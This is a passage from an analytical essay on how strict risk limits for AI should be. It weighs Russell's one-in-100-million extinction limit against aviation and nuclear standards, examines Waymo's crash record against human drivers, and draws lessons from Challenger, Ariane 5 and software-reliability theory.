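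Levy and Perl say that engineers cannot derive δ, because it expresses how much harm a society will accept. They credit aviation's figure to decades of expert deliberation. But the regulators who worked out that figure for Concorde could start from an accident record, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that many uses of AI don't have one. Their certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and they leave general-purpose models as an open problem. The certificate also lapses when the developer materially changes the system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many products rely on another company's model, which may change without notice, so a product's owner might not know its certificate had lapsed.

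For driverless cars and robots, He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, state the requirement as a formula. Let f(x) be 1 if the machine fails in situation x and 0 if it doesn't. The average of f over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs, is the failure rate, and the requirement is

E[f(x)] < θ

where θ is the risk threshold. A safety property would demand f(x) = 0 in every situation, which the paper considers impractical to prove for a car in real traffic. Engineers would instead prove a bound they can reach and then keep lowering it.

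The paper's examples of θ use different units: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for crashes of driverless cars. Asking the public is a reasonable way to choose a limit, but only half the respondents in the research behind the driverless-car figure found that level of risk acceptable. It is also unclear whether anyone can verify rates this low.

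### Russell's one in 100 million

Russell has proposed a limit on the risk of extinction. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, he said the risk that the human race would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in ...", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He tied this figure to the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

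In an interview the same month, he reached a similar figure from nuclear power. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes him as saying that if one in ten million a year is acceptable for a meltdown, the limit for extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch's version uses one in a million for a meltdown but still one in 100 million for extinction. The American limit for core damage, one in 10,000 a year, is looser than either meltdown figure, partly because a containment building can keep a damaged core from hurting anyone outside. The nuclear comparison is a good reason to set a much stricter limit for extinction than for a meltdown, but it doesn't produce a particular number.

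Using the asteroid comparison to set a limit also requires deciding how much risk AI may add. If the natural risk of extinction is one in 100 million a year, allowing AI to add the same amount would double the risk. Under a rule like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, AI could add only 0.1 per cent of the natural risk, or one in 100 billion a year.

Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are now "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The heads of AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Russell's multiple is about right if a 10 per cent chance is spread over a century, at 0.1 per cent a year. If the whole 10 per cent fell in one year, the risk would be at least ten million times too high. The gap is so wide that a regulator's choice among his limits hardly matters.

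Unlike Yudkowsky, Russell believes that a safe superintelligence is possible, so he intends the limit as a condition that developers could one day meet. But he sometimes comes closer to demanding certainty. In the same interview, he compared advanced AI to an aircraft that carries the whole world and never lands, and said that nobody should board "unless we are absolutely sure that everyone has done their job".

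### Why aviation's number cannot simply be copied

It might seem simpler to give AI the limit that airliners have. But the most severe category in the FAA's scale starts at two deaths and has nothing above it, because no failure of one aircraft could kill everybody. Applied to human extinction, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives

10⁻⁹ × 8,760 hours ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year

9 × 10⁻⁶ × 8 billion people ≈ 70,000 expected deaths per year.

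Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million expected lives.

An airliner with 300 people aboard and one failure condition at the limit has 300 × 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ expected deaths per hour. For extinction to cause no more than that, its rate could be at most

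3 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per hour,

which is about 27 million times stricter than aviation's figure.

This calculation compares one failure condition on one aircraft with a danger to the whole world. A regulator could equally well start from all the world's aircraft. If airliners fly 50 million hours a year, each with a hundred failure conditions at the limit and 300 people aboard, the limit allows five catastrophes and 1,500 deaths a year, far more than airlines actually have. An extinction risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year would give the same expected number of deaths.

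| Limit on the probability of extinction | Per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation's figure, copied unchanged | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 70,000 |
| Matched to all airliners at their limits | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 |
| Russell's figure | 10⁻⁸ | 80 |
| Matched to one failure condition on one airliner | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.003 |

All four limits in the table are based on an existing practice or a natural risk, and the strictest is nearly 30 million times lower than the loosest. They also cover only people alive now. Benthall (2026) notes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the loss could include every human life until the sun burns out, which would make each limit look too lax.

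The time period matters as well. Compton's limit of 3 in a million was for a single bomb test, while Russell's applies every year and would add up to the same total risk in 300 years. The aviation figure can also be too strict for smaller harms. A failed emergency brake might kill one or two people, so Levy and Perl's 10⁻⁹ per hour allows over a hundred times fewer expected deaths than the same rate does on a full airliner.

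### What binds general-purpose AI now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Most of what they have published since then are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that these stand in for risk and don't express it as the likelihood and severity of harm. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' wording on cyberattacks in July 2026:

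- Google DeepMind's threshold is enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
- OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy said that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present", and the version of February 2026 dropped the category.

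DeepMind's wording is the closest to a limit on risk, but it doesn't say how much expected harm counts as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but doesn't say how probable such harm is allowed to be. Its higher threshold, "Critical", covers capabilities that present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector", and "meaningful" could mean one in ten or one in a million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0 per cent for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same criticism of "meaningful uplift", the usual phrase for help with biological weapons. That phrase identifies the right danger, but nobody can enforce it consistently.

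California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) but set no limit on its probability. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), SB 53 requires developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets them choose those thresholds. Congress had passed no binding AI law by early 2026.

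Levy and Perl found no numerical definition of acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI treaty or the voluntary framework of the US standards agency NIST. The NIST framework suggests that a risk may be intolerable where "catastrophic risks are present", without specifying how likely a catastrophe has to be. The AI Act sets a precise threshold for extra duties on general-purpose models, 10²⁵ computing operations, but this measures the scale of a model's training rather than its risk. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, has them define their own tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and lets them estimate risks in numbers or in words. A developer can therefore satisfy all these rules without estimating the probability of a catastrophe numerically.

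Developers might gain from a common limit. Each company's precautions do less good if its rivals take none, and a company with strict rules risks falling behind. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists risk thresholds among the areas where competitors could cooperate, as Boeing and Airbus do on safety information.

### Guesses and permissions

Critics object that the estimates are guesses presented as measurements. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the alarm when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent. Russell shares some of these doubts. He testified that he didn't know where such figures came from, and he called one economist's 25 per cent a "best guess".

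Benthall argues that the danger is undefined. Risk analysts multiply the probability of a hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, but in the extinction debate the hazard is just "AI", which could mean almost anything. This objection is weaker against an estimate for a particular kind of cyberattack, but even there, errors multiply. If a calculation multiplies five estimates and each could be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Song and colleagues, whose document drew on more than 100 researchers and officials, describe quantitative risk assessment for AI as an open area of research.

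A rough estimate can be enough to reject a system. If the best estimate of the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the limit is one in 100 million, the risk would still be far above the limit even if the estimate were too high by a factor of 243. Approving a system is much harder, because the developer would need an estimate reliable down to one in 100 million, and no existing method provides one. For now, Russell's limit would work as a ban on any system that might plausibly cause extinction, although he presents it as a test that AI could pass.

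Another objection is that once a regulator declares a risk of 1 in 100,000 acceptable, a company just below that limit has permission to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it, and little reason to reduce it further. Levy and Perl expect that a certified failure rate could become a legal benchmark, which might protect a company after its product kills someone. British safety law addresses part of this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even where they already meet a limit.

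Levy and Perl reply that people accept such harms anyway, usually without saying so. When governments set speed limits, they accept some road deaths in return for faster travel. Similarly, a company that releases an AI model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a probability. If the limit is public, the people who bear the risk can at least dispute it.

This is a good answer to the worry about licensing, since a regulator that names no number may permit just as much harm. It is a weaker answer to the worry about guesses, because publishing a poor estimate doesn't improve it, and people who trust the estimate may stop looking for dangers it left out. But a rough number can be better than none. The AASHTO formula for bridges also multiplies uncertain quantities, yet the owner of the Francis Scott Key Bridge could have used it to learn that the bridge was at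 risk before the *Dali* hit it.

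## The case for comparing AI with what it replaces

A fixed limit on risk can keep a system off the market even when the alternative kills more people. Some researchers therefore consider an AI system good enough if people are safer with it than without it. They argue that waiting for near-zero failure means losing people whom an imperfect system would have saved. Driverless cars are the best place to examine this argument, because about 40,000 people die on American roads each year and one company, Waymo, has published enough data for outsiders to check its record.

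### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the policy institute RAND, modelled how delaying autonomous cars would affect American road deaths up to 2070. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become 90 per cent safer by 2035 and do 80 per cent of all driving after 40 years. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and buyers take 30 years to switch. The early cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070 and the late ones 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves tried.

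The initial 10 per cent improvement in safety contributes little to that total. Cars 10 per cent safer would save about 400 lives a year if they did a tenth of American driving, while cars 90 per cent safer would save 28,800 if they did 80 per cent of it. An early start helps in the model because people take decades to replace their cars and driverless cars improve as they drive more miles. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right answer was probably somewhere between the two policies. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time.

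The choice that RAND modelled never quite arose, because nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo opened a taxi service in Phoenix that year with its own fleet and expanded city by city, so it could improve its cars on public roads without mass sales.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

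| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents three crashes, compared with the 58 that average drivers would have had. Because the count is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true reduction is wide, from about 85 to 99 per cent.

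The figures for human drivers come from police records and exclude motorways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the any-injury figure to account for the roughly one third of injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal road safety agency, even a scraped undercarriage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the reports and counted only the incidents in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, which were 22 per cent of 736. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million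 miles was 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in both analyses, but the human benchmarks differ widely. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers estimate 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to crash-prone streets, whereas the IIHS used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there by Waymo's benchmark and about 76 per cent fewer by the IIHS benchmark.

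### What the critics dispute

Several academics told David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the comparison was premature. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said that Waymo's cars had mostly kept to slow city streets and that he had seen no unbiased analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* took the opposite view, but quoted a defender of Waymo who agreed that the numbers would be more credible if they came from someone other than Waymo. The IIHS study has since partly addressed that concern.

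Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that Waymo's cars run empty for about half their miles in California, so there are fewer people aboard to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody in them. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they go off have fallen by about as much as injuries. That is a good reply for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in injuries comes from safer driving and how much from empty seats.

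Missy Cummings of George Mason University objected that Waymo's safety record includes help from remote staff, whose role the company has not fully disclosed. Counting that help is fair when comparing the taxi service's safety with that of human drivers. But the record may not hold if Waymo later has fewer helpers per car.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare, because they are rare. Waymo groups them with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough to report them separately. In their first 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes and weren't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of Berkeley noted that this was a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But at that average, the expected number of deaths in 127 million miles is about 1.6, and the chance of two or more is about 47 per cent, so the two crashes don't show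 that Waymo is worse.

Raifman's comparison also mixes units. It counts every fatal crash that involves a Waymo, then compares the result with deaths per mile for all traffic, which makes Waymo look worse than it is. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car crashed after 100. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes in its 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one, so that doesn't prove much either. Koopman thinks a clear comparison of deaths will take around 2 billion miles, and RAND once estimated that demonstrating safety could take as many as hundreds of billions.

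Nobody can make this comparison for other companies because they must report crashes but not mileage, a gap that IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticizes. The IIHS researchers counted 41 crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, but could not calculate a crash rate without knowing the mileage.

### Treating cars like aircraft

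Families for Safe Streets, an American campaign group, thinks "safer than human drivers" is far too low a standard for driverless cars. *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Streetsblog, June 2026) sets out the group's alternative, the "Gain & Guard Rule", which would require driverless cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never less safe in any set of conditions for which a regulator approves them. The long-term goal is for them to be a hundred times safer. The group also wants oversight like aviation's, including independent certification before cars carry passengers, mandatory incident reports and outside investigation of crashes.

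It gives commercial aviation as up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile. Starting from one death per 80 million miles, the standards compare like this:

| Standard | Deaths per billion miles | Deaths a year at that rate on all US roads |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers now | 12.5 | 40,000 |
| Ten times safer | 1.25 | 4,000 |
| A hundred times safer | 0.125 | 400 |
| Airlines, at 1,000 times safer | 0.0125 | 40 |

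The last row is approximate, since the road figure is per vehicle-mile and includes pedestrians. Aircraft also compare better with cars per mile than per hour, because they are faster. An airliner at 500 miles an hour travels 12.5 times as far in an hour as a car at 40, so if flying is a thousand times safer per mile, it is about eighty times safer per hour.

RAND called cars that are 90 per cent safer than human drivers nearly perfect. That is the same as ten times safer, which is the campaigners' minimum. Their rule therefore also compares the cars with human drivers, with a margin added. The disagreement is mostly about the size of that margin, and about who has to prove what before the cars go on the road.

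*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, argues for a target close to aviation's. It says the FAA first wanted computerised flight controls to be as reliable as wings, that is, never to fail. Engineers could not design to that standard, and in 1974 the FAA settled on a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. American road deaths come to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per vehicle-hour, 500 times as high. The column warns that driverless cars only as safe as people would kill about 100 Americans a day, and says society probably would not accept this from machines. A defender of comparison can answer that human drivers already kill that many. The column's objection holds only if a death caused by a machine is worse than one caused by a driver, or if public anger would stop the cars, as Kalra feared.

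*Should We Expect Self-Driving Cars to Be as Safe as Airplanes?* quotes a better objection from Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, who observed that when a Boeing 737 crashes, nobody asks whether 737s crash more than other planes. Investigators look for the fault and the manufacturer fixes it, however good the plane's safety record was. A car company could be held to the same duty even if its cars are already safer than human drivers.

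However, requiring a margin can delay cars that would already save lives. Suppose that cars five times safer than people are ready to do a tenth of American driving. They would save 3,200 lives a year, and cars ten times safer would save 3,600. If regulators waited one year for the better cars, they would lose 3,200 lives to gain 400 a year, and it would take eight years to make up the loss. If the first cars would have improved on the road anyway, waiting might never make up for the lives lost. But a margin protects people if the measurements are wrong, and the San Francisco benchmarks show how wrong they might be.

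Waymo's own figures show that it is about 19 times safer than human drivers for serious injuries, which exceeds a tenfold margin, but less than six times safer for all injuries. IIHS figures put it at about five times safer for all injuries. Other people's driving accounts for much of the remaining harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that it counted as serious and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. In Waymo's data, a tenfold reduction would allow about 102 injury crashes, and front-to-rear crashes alone account for 88. A company's cars could therefore drive almost flawlessly and still struggle to meet the tenfold rule while people drive the cars behind them.

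### What regulators require

Most driverless-vehicle rules use a careful human driver as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", or for roads that are safer with the vehicles than without them. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, forbids reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and uses a model of a skilled driver's reactions to determine which are preventable. UNECE, the UN body responsible, has since drawn up broader rules based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

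The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving comes closest to setting a numerical standard, suggesting an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation based on European accident data. That is a fifth of the death rate on American roads and 100 times the figure aviation uses for a single failure condition. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

A careful driver is a stricter standard than an average one, since the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues therefore say that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". But nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rate from crash statistics. Waymo tests its software in simulation against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. Applying the law's careful-driver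 standard therefore depends largely on a model rather than on measured crash rates.

### A comparison by random assignment

Waymo and its critics argue about benchmarks because nobody assigned people to driverless or ordinary cars at random. Medical researchers can run randomised trials, and in Sweden they assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by radiologists with the help of AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers (338 of 420), compared with 73.8 per cent without it (262 of 355), and did not increase false alarms. Earlier results had shown that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44 per cent.

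The AI-supported screening missed 82 cancers, which were found between screenings. Both methods would fail a standard of no missed cancers, but the trial is a good reason to use the AI if the standard is how it compares with the method it would replace.

Even in this trial, the choice of outcome matters. The two groups were nearly the same size, yet doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 82 cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening is meant to prevent, compared with 93 in the other group, but that difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did, but it is weaker evidence that women will live longer.

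### Choosing the alternative

Whether a driverless taxi improves safety can depend on whether it replaces a drunk driver, a professional driver or a bus. Impact NYC, a group, concluded that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says this finding is wrong. A tougher comparison made little difference in an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

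Comparing safety per mile also assumes that the number of miles stays the same. If driverless taxis are pleasant enough to draw people off trains and buses, traffic will increase. Koopman therefore argues for counting deaths per head of population instead. Waymo calculates that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent to cancel its safety gain. That figure is too low, because if crashes per mile fall by 80 per cent, driving would have to increase fivefold to bring the total number of crashes back to where it was. But people who switched from trains to driverless taxis would be less safe than before.

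### Shared faults and hidden losers

A bad software update reaches every car in a fleet, whereas a tired driver endangers the people nearby. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major junctions. This was a common-cause failure, and crash statistics include it only if somebody hits a stopped car. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses.

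Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, because miles driven on the old software are weak evidence of how safe the new software is. If companies did this literally, every new version would start without a safety record. A company with a large fleet can at least detect a bad update quickly. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have nearly one serious crash a week, instead of one every five months. But people would still be hurt before the company noticed, and a rare fault that affected many cars on the same day could do its damage before anyone saw a trend.

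The people a system harms may also be different from the people it saves. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. A human driver would probably have stopped, and any lives that driverless cars saved elsewhere would not have reduced her injuries.

An average can conceal a whole group in this position. Imagine a car that is 20 times safer than people on 99 per cent of its miles and three times as dangerous on the rest, perhaps near schools. If human risk is the same everywhere, its relative risk is

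0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 3 ≈ 0.08,

which makes it about 12 times safer on average. It would pass the first half of the Gain & Guard Rule and fail the second, which is there to catch such cases. The second half is much harder to check, because each group has few crashes. Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists. In the earlier and smaller IIHS sample, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. That is compatible with cyclists being much safer or much worse off.

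### Systems that replace nothing

A driverless car does one task, and a century of records shows how badly humans do it. General-purpose AI has no such record to be compared with, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. Only about one airline flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, and regulators could work towards that rate by tracking whether aircraft landed safely. An AI that can do most intellectual work can fail in as many ways as human intelligence can, so tracking any single outcome would not be enough.

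Researchers can still compare AI with what it replaces for some uses. A chatbot's medical advice, for example, might be worse than a doctor's but better than what patients would find by themselves. It is much less clear what to compare when the same model also lets an amateur attempt a cyberattack that no amateur could attempt before. Without the model there would be no attack, so any harm the attack causes is additional.

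For a superintelligence, the alternative is a world without one. If people count only the danger, this comparison sets a very strict standard, because the natural risk of extinction is tiny, around the one in 100 million a year that Russell proposed as a limit. If they also count hoped-for benefits, the standard can become extremely lax. About 60 million people die each year. A superintelligence that prevented half of those deaths would, in expectation, save more people now alive than it killed, even if it carried an extinction risk of 0.3 per cent a year, which is 300,000 times Russell's limit. Neither the benefit nor the risk in this calculation is based on a track record like that of Waymo's cars.

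## What a single failure disproves

People who demand almost no failures from advanced AI argue that one counterexample refutes a claim of safety, however many successes came before it. That is correct for a universal claim, but only if the failure happened under the conditions that the claim stated. Suppose a manufacturer claims that, provided the brakes work, its driverless car never hits a pedestrian in daylight on a dry road. The car then hits someone. Investigators could reach any of three findings:

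- The claim was false. The sun was up, the road was dry and the brakes worked, but the car hit the pedestrian anyway.
- An assumption was false. The brakes failed, although the manufacturer had relied on them.
- The claim never covered the case. The car hit the pedestrian at night.

If the brakes failed, the claim as worded may still be true, but the manufacturer's case for selling the car no longer holds, because it also assumed working brakes. If the crash happened at night, the claim and the assumption may both be true, and the mistake was letting the car drive in conditions where nobody had shown it to be safe.

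The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 because its software relied on a false assumption. Some of the guidance code came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Engineers had good reason to think that, on Ariane 4, a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed would never outgrow the memory set aside for it. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so the number overflowed, the guidance units shut down and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) give the defect a probability of 1 of causing the loss of the mission.

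Rushby thinks mistaken requirements and assumptions are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. In these cases, the programmers correctly implement a specification that is wrong.

The inspectors who found the Francis Scott Key Bridge in satisfactory condition were assessing deterioration, so its collapse after a ship hit it didn't disprove their finding. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public can't easily defend itself this way. Users can type whatever they like, so a safety claim that covers only expected questions leaves out much of the actual use. Adding conditions can keep the claim true, but each condition leaves more users unprotected.

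### Deciding what counts as a failure

A builder can also protect a claim by changing the meaning of "failure". *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes several examples at NASA. The physicist Richard Feynman found them while serving on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*.

On earlier flights, hot gas had partly eroded the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the shuttle's booster rockets. In one case the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that had made a seal fail in an experiment, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The beam has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for a crack. Likewise, the O-rings were not supposed to erode, so the design had already failed on flights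 that landed safely.

The main engines had a similar history. The FAA counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA ended up counting only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. If NASA had kept to the stricter definitions, it would have had counterexamples before anyone died.

### Very small failure rates

No single failure can strictly refute a claim about a failure rate, but a claim of a very small rate is nearly as exposed as a universal one. If a system is supposed to fail once in a billion hours, the chance that it fails at least once in its first million hours is

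1 − e^(−10⁻⁹ × 10⁶) ≈ 0.001, or one in 1,000.

If a system is claimed to fail once in a billion hours, the chance of a failure in its first million hours is about 0.1 per cent if the claim is true and 63 per cent if the true rate is one in a million hours. A failure in that time therefore favours the higher rate by about 630 to 1. If those are the only two possible rates, someone who was 90 per cent sure of the claim should now be about 1.4 per cent sure, but someone who was 99.9 per cent sure should still be about 61 per cent sure, so it matters how good the earlier evidence was.

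A single failure is much weaker evidence against a modest claim. If a company claims one failure in 10,000 hours and the claim is true, there is still a 39 per cent chance of a failure in the first 5,000. How people came to notice the failure also matters. If 1,000 different systems all exactly meet the limit of one failure in a billion hours, and each runs for a million hours, about one will fail by chance, and people will hear about that one.

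The shuttle programme had two rival estimates to compare. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. The probability of 24 successes followed by a loss is

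- 0.99²⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0079 by the engineers' estimate
- 0.99999²⁴ × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00001 by the managers' estimate.

The accident record therefore favoured the engineers' estimate by about 790 to 1, and almost all of that evidence came from the one failure. The 24 successes alone favoured the managers' estimate, but only by about 1.3 to 1, since both estimates made 24 safe flights in a row likely.

The loss did not show that 1 in 100 was exactly right, since a rate of 1 in 25 would have fitted the record about twice as well. NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and flew 135 missions in all, a rate of one loss in about 68 flights.

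NASA had reason to doubt the managers' estimate even without an accident. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought that with special care the failure rate might fall below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

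### How doubt limits a claim

An estimate can also be far too low because the person who made it might be wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work out how much this matters. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and can say nothing about the remaining 1 per cent. In the worst case, the system fails once in 100,000 uses if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The chance that it fails on the next use is then

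0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

That is a thousand times the rate the expert named, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's doubt. By the same reasoning, an AI developer who is 99.9 per cent confident in a claimed failure rate of one in a billion has ruled out only a failure chance above about one in 1,000. This worst case assumes that the system always fails if the claim is wrong, which is very pessimistic because such a system would be caught early in testing. But to justify a lower limit, the developer needs evidence about how the system behaves if the claim is wrong.

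### The probability of perfection

Rushby credits Bev Littlewood with a solution to the puzzle of how DO-178's extra reviews and tests could make software a hundred times more reliable. Littlewood's idea is to treat the makers of critical software as claiming that it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long people use it. This is a stronger claim than correctness, because the software must not only do what its requirements say but also have the right requirements.

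Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can have a degree of belief that it is, called the probability of perfection. One way to picture this is as the fraction of programs that would never fail, out of all those that similar teams might have written for the same job with the same methods.

Since a perfect program never fails, the probability that a program fails on a given use is

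P(fails) = P(fails given that it is imperfect) × P(imperfect).

If the assessor has no idea how often an imperfect version would fail, the cautious assumption is that it would fail every time. The first factor is then 1, and

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect).

This formula connects a universal claim to a failure rate. An assessor who is 99.9 per cent sure that a program is perfect can put the chance of failure at no more than one in 1,000. The same limit holds for the program's whole life, because a program without faults doesn't become more likely to fail with use.

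Bertolino and Strigini show why this matters for systems that people use very often. They calculated the chance that a system with a given failure rate gets through its whole service life without failing:

| System | Uses in its life | Fails once in a billion uses | Fails once in 10 million uses | Fails once in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear shutdown system | 60 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 94% |
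| Critical system on 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 99.6% | 70% | About 0 |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | 5% | About 0 | About 0 |

If an assessor is justified in being 90 per cent sure that the software is perfect, the chance of no failures is at least 90 per cent in every row. For the cars, this is far higher than the chance with a failure rate of one in a billion. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day would reach the cars' three billion uses in three days, so even a tiny failure rate would produce failures almost at once.

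Nobody has grounds to be 90 per cent sure that a chatbot is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini thought such confidence plausible for a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a single kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. They gave word processors and telephone-exchange software a negligible chance of being free of defects. If P(imperfect) is close to 1, the limit on P(fails) is also close to 1, so the formula gives no useful limit.

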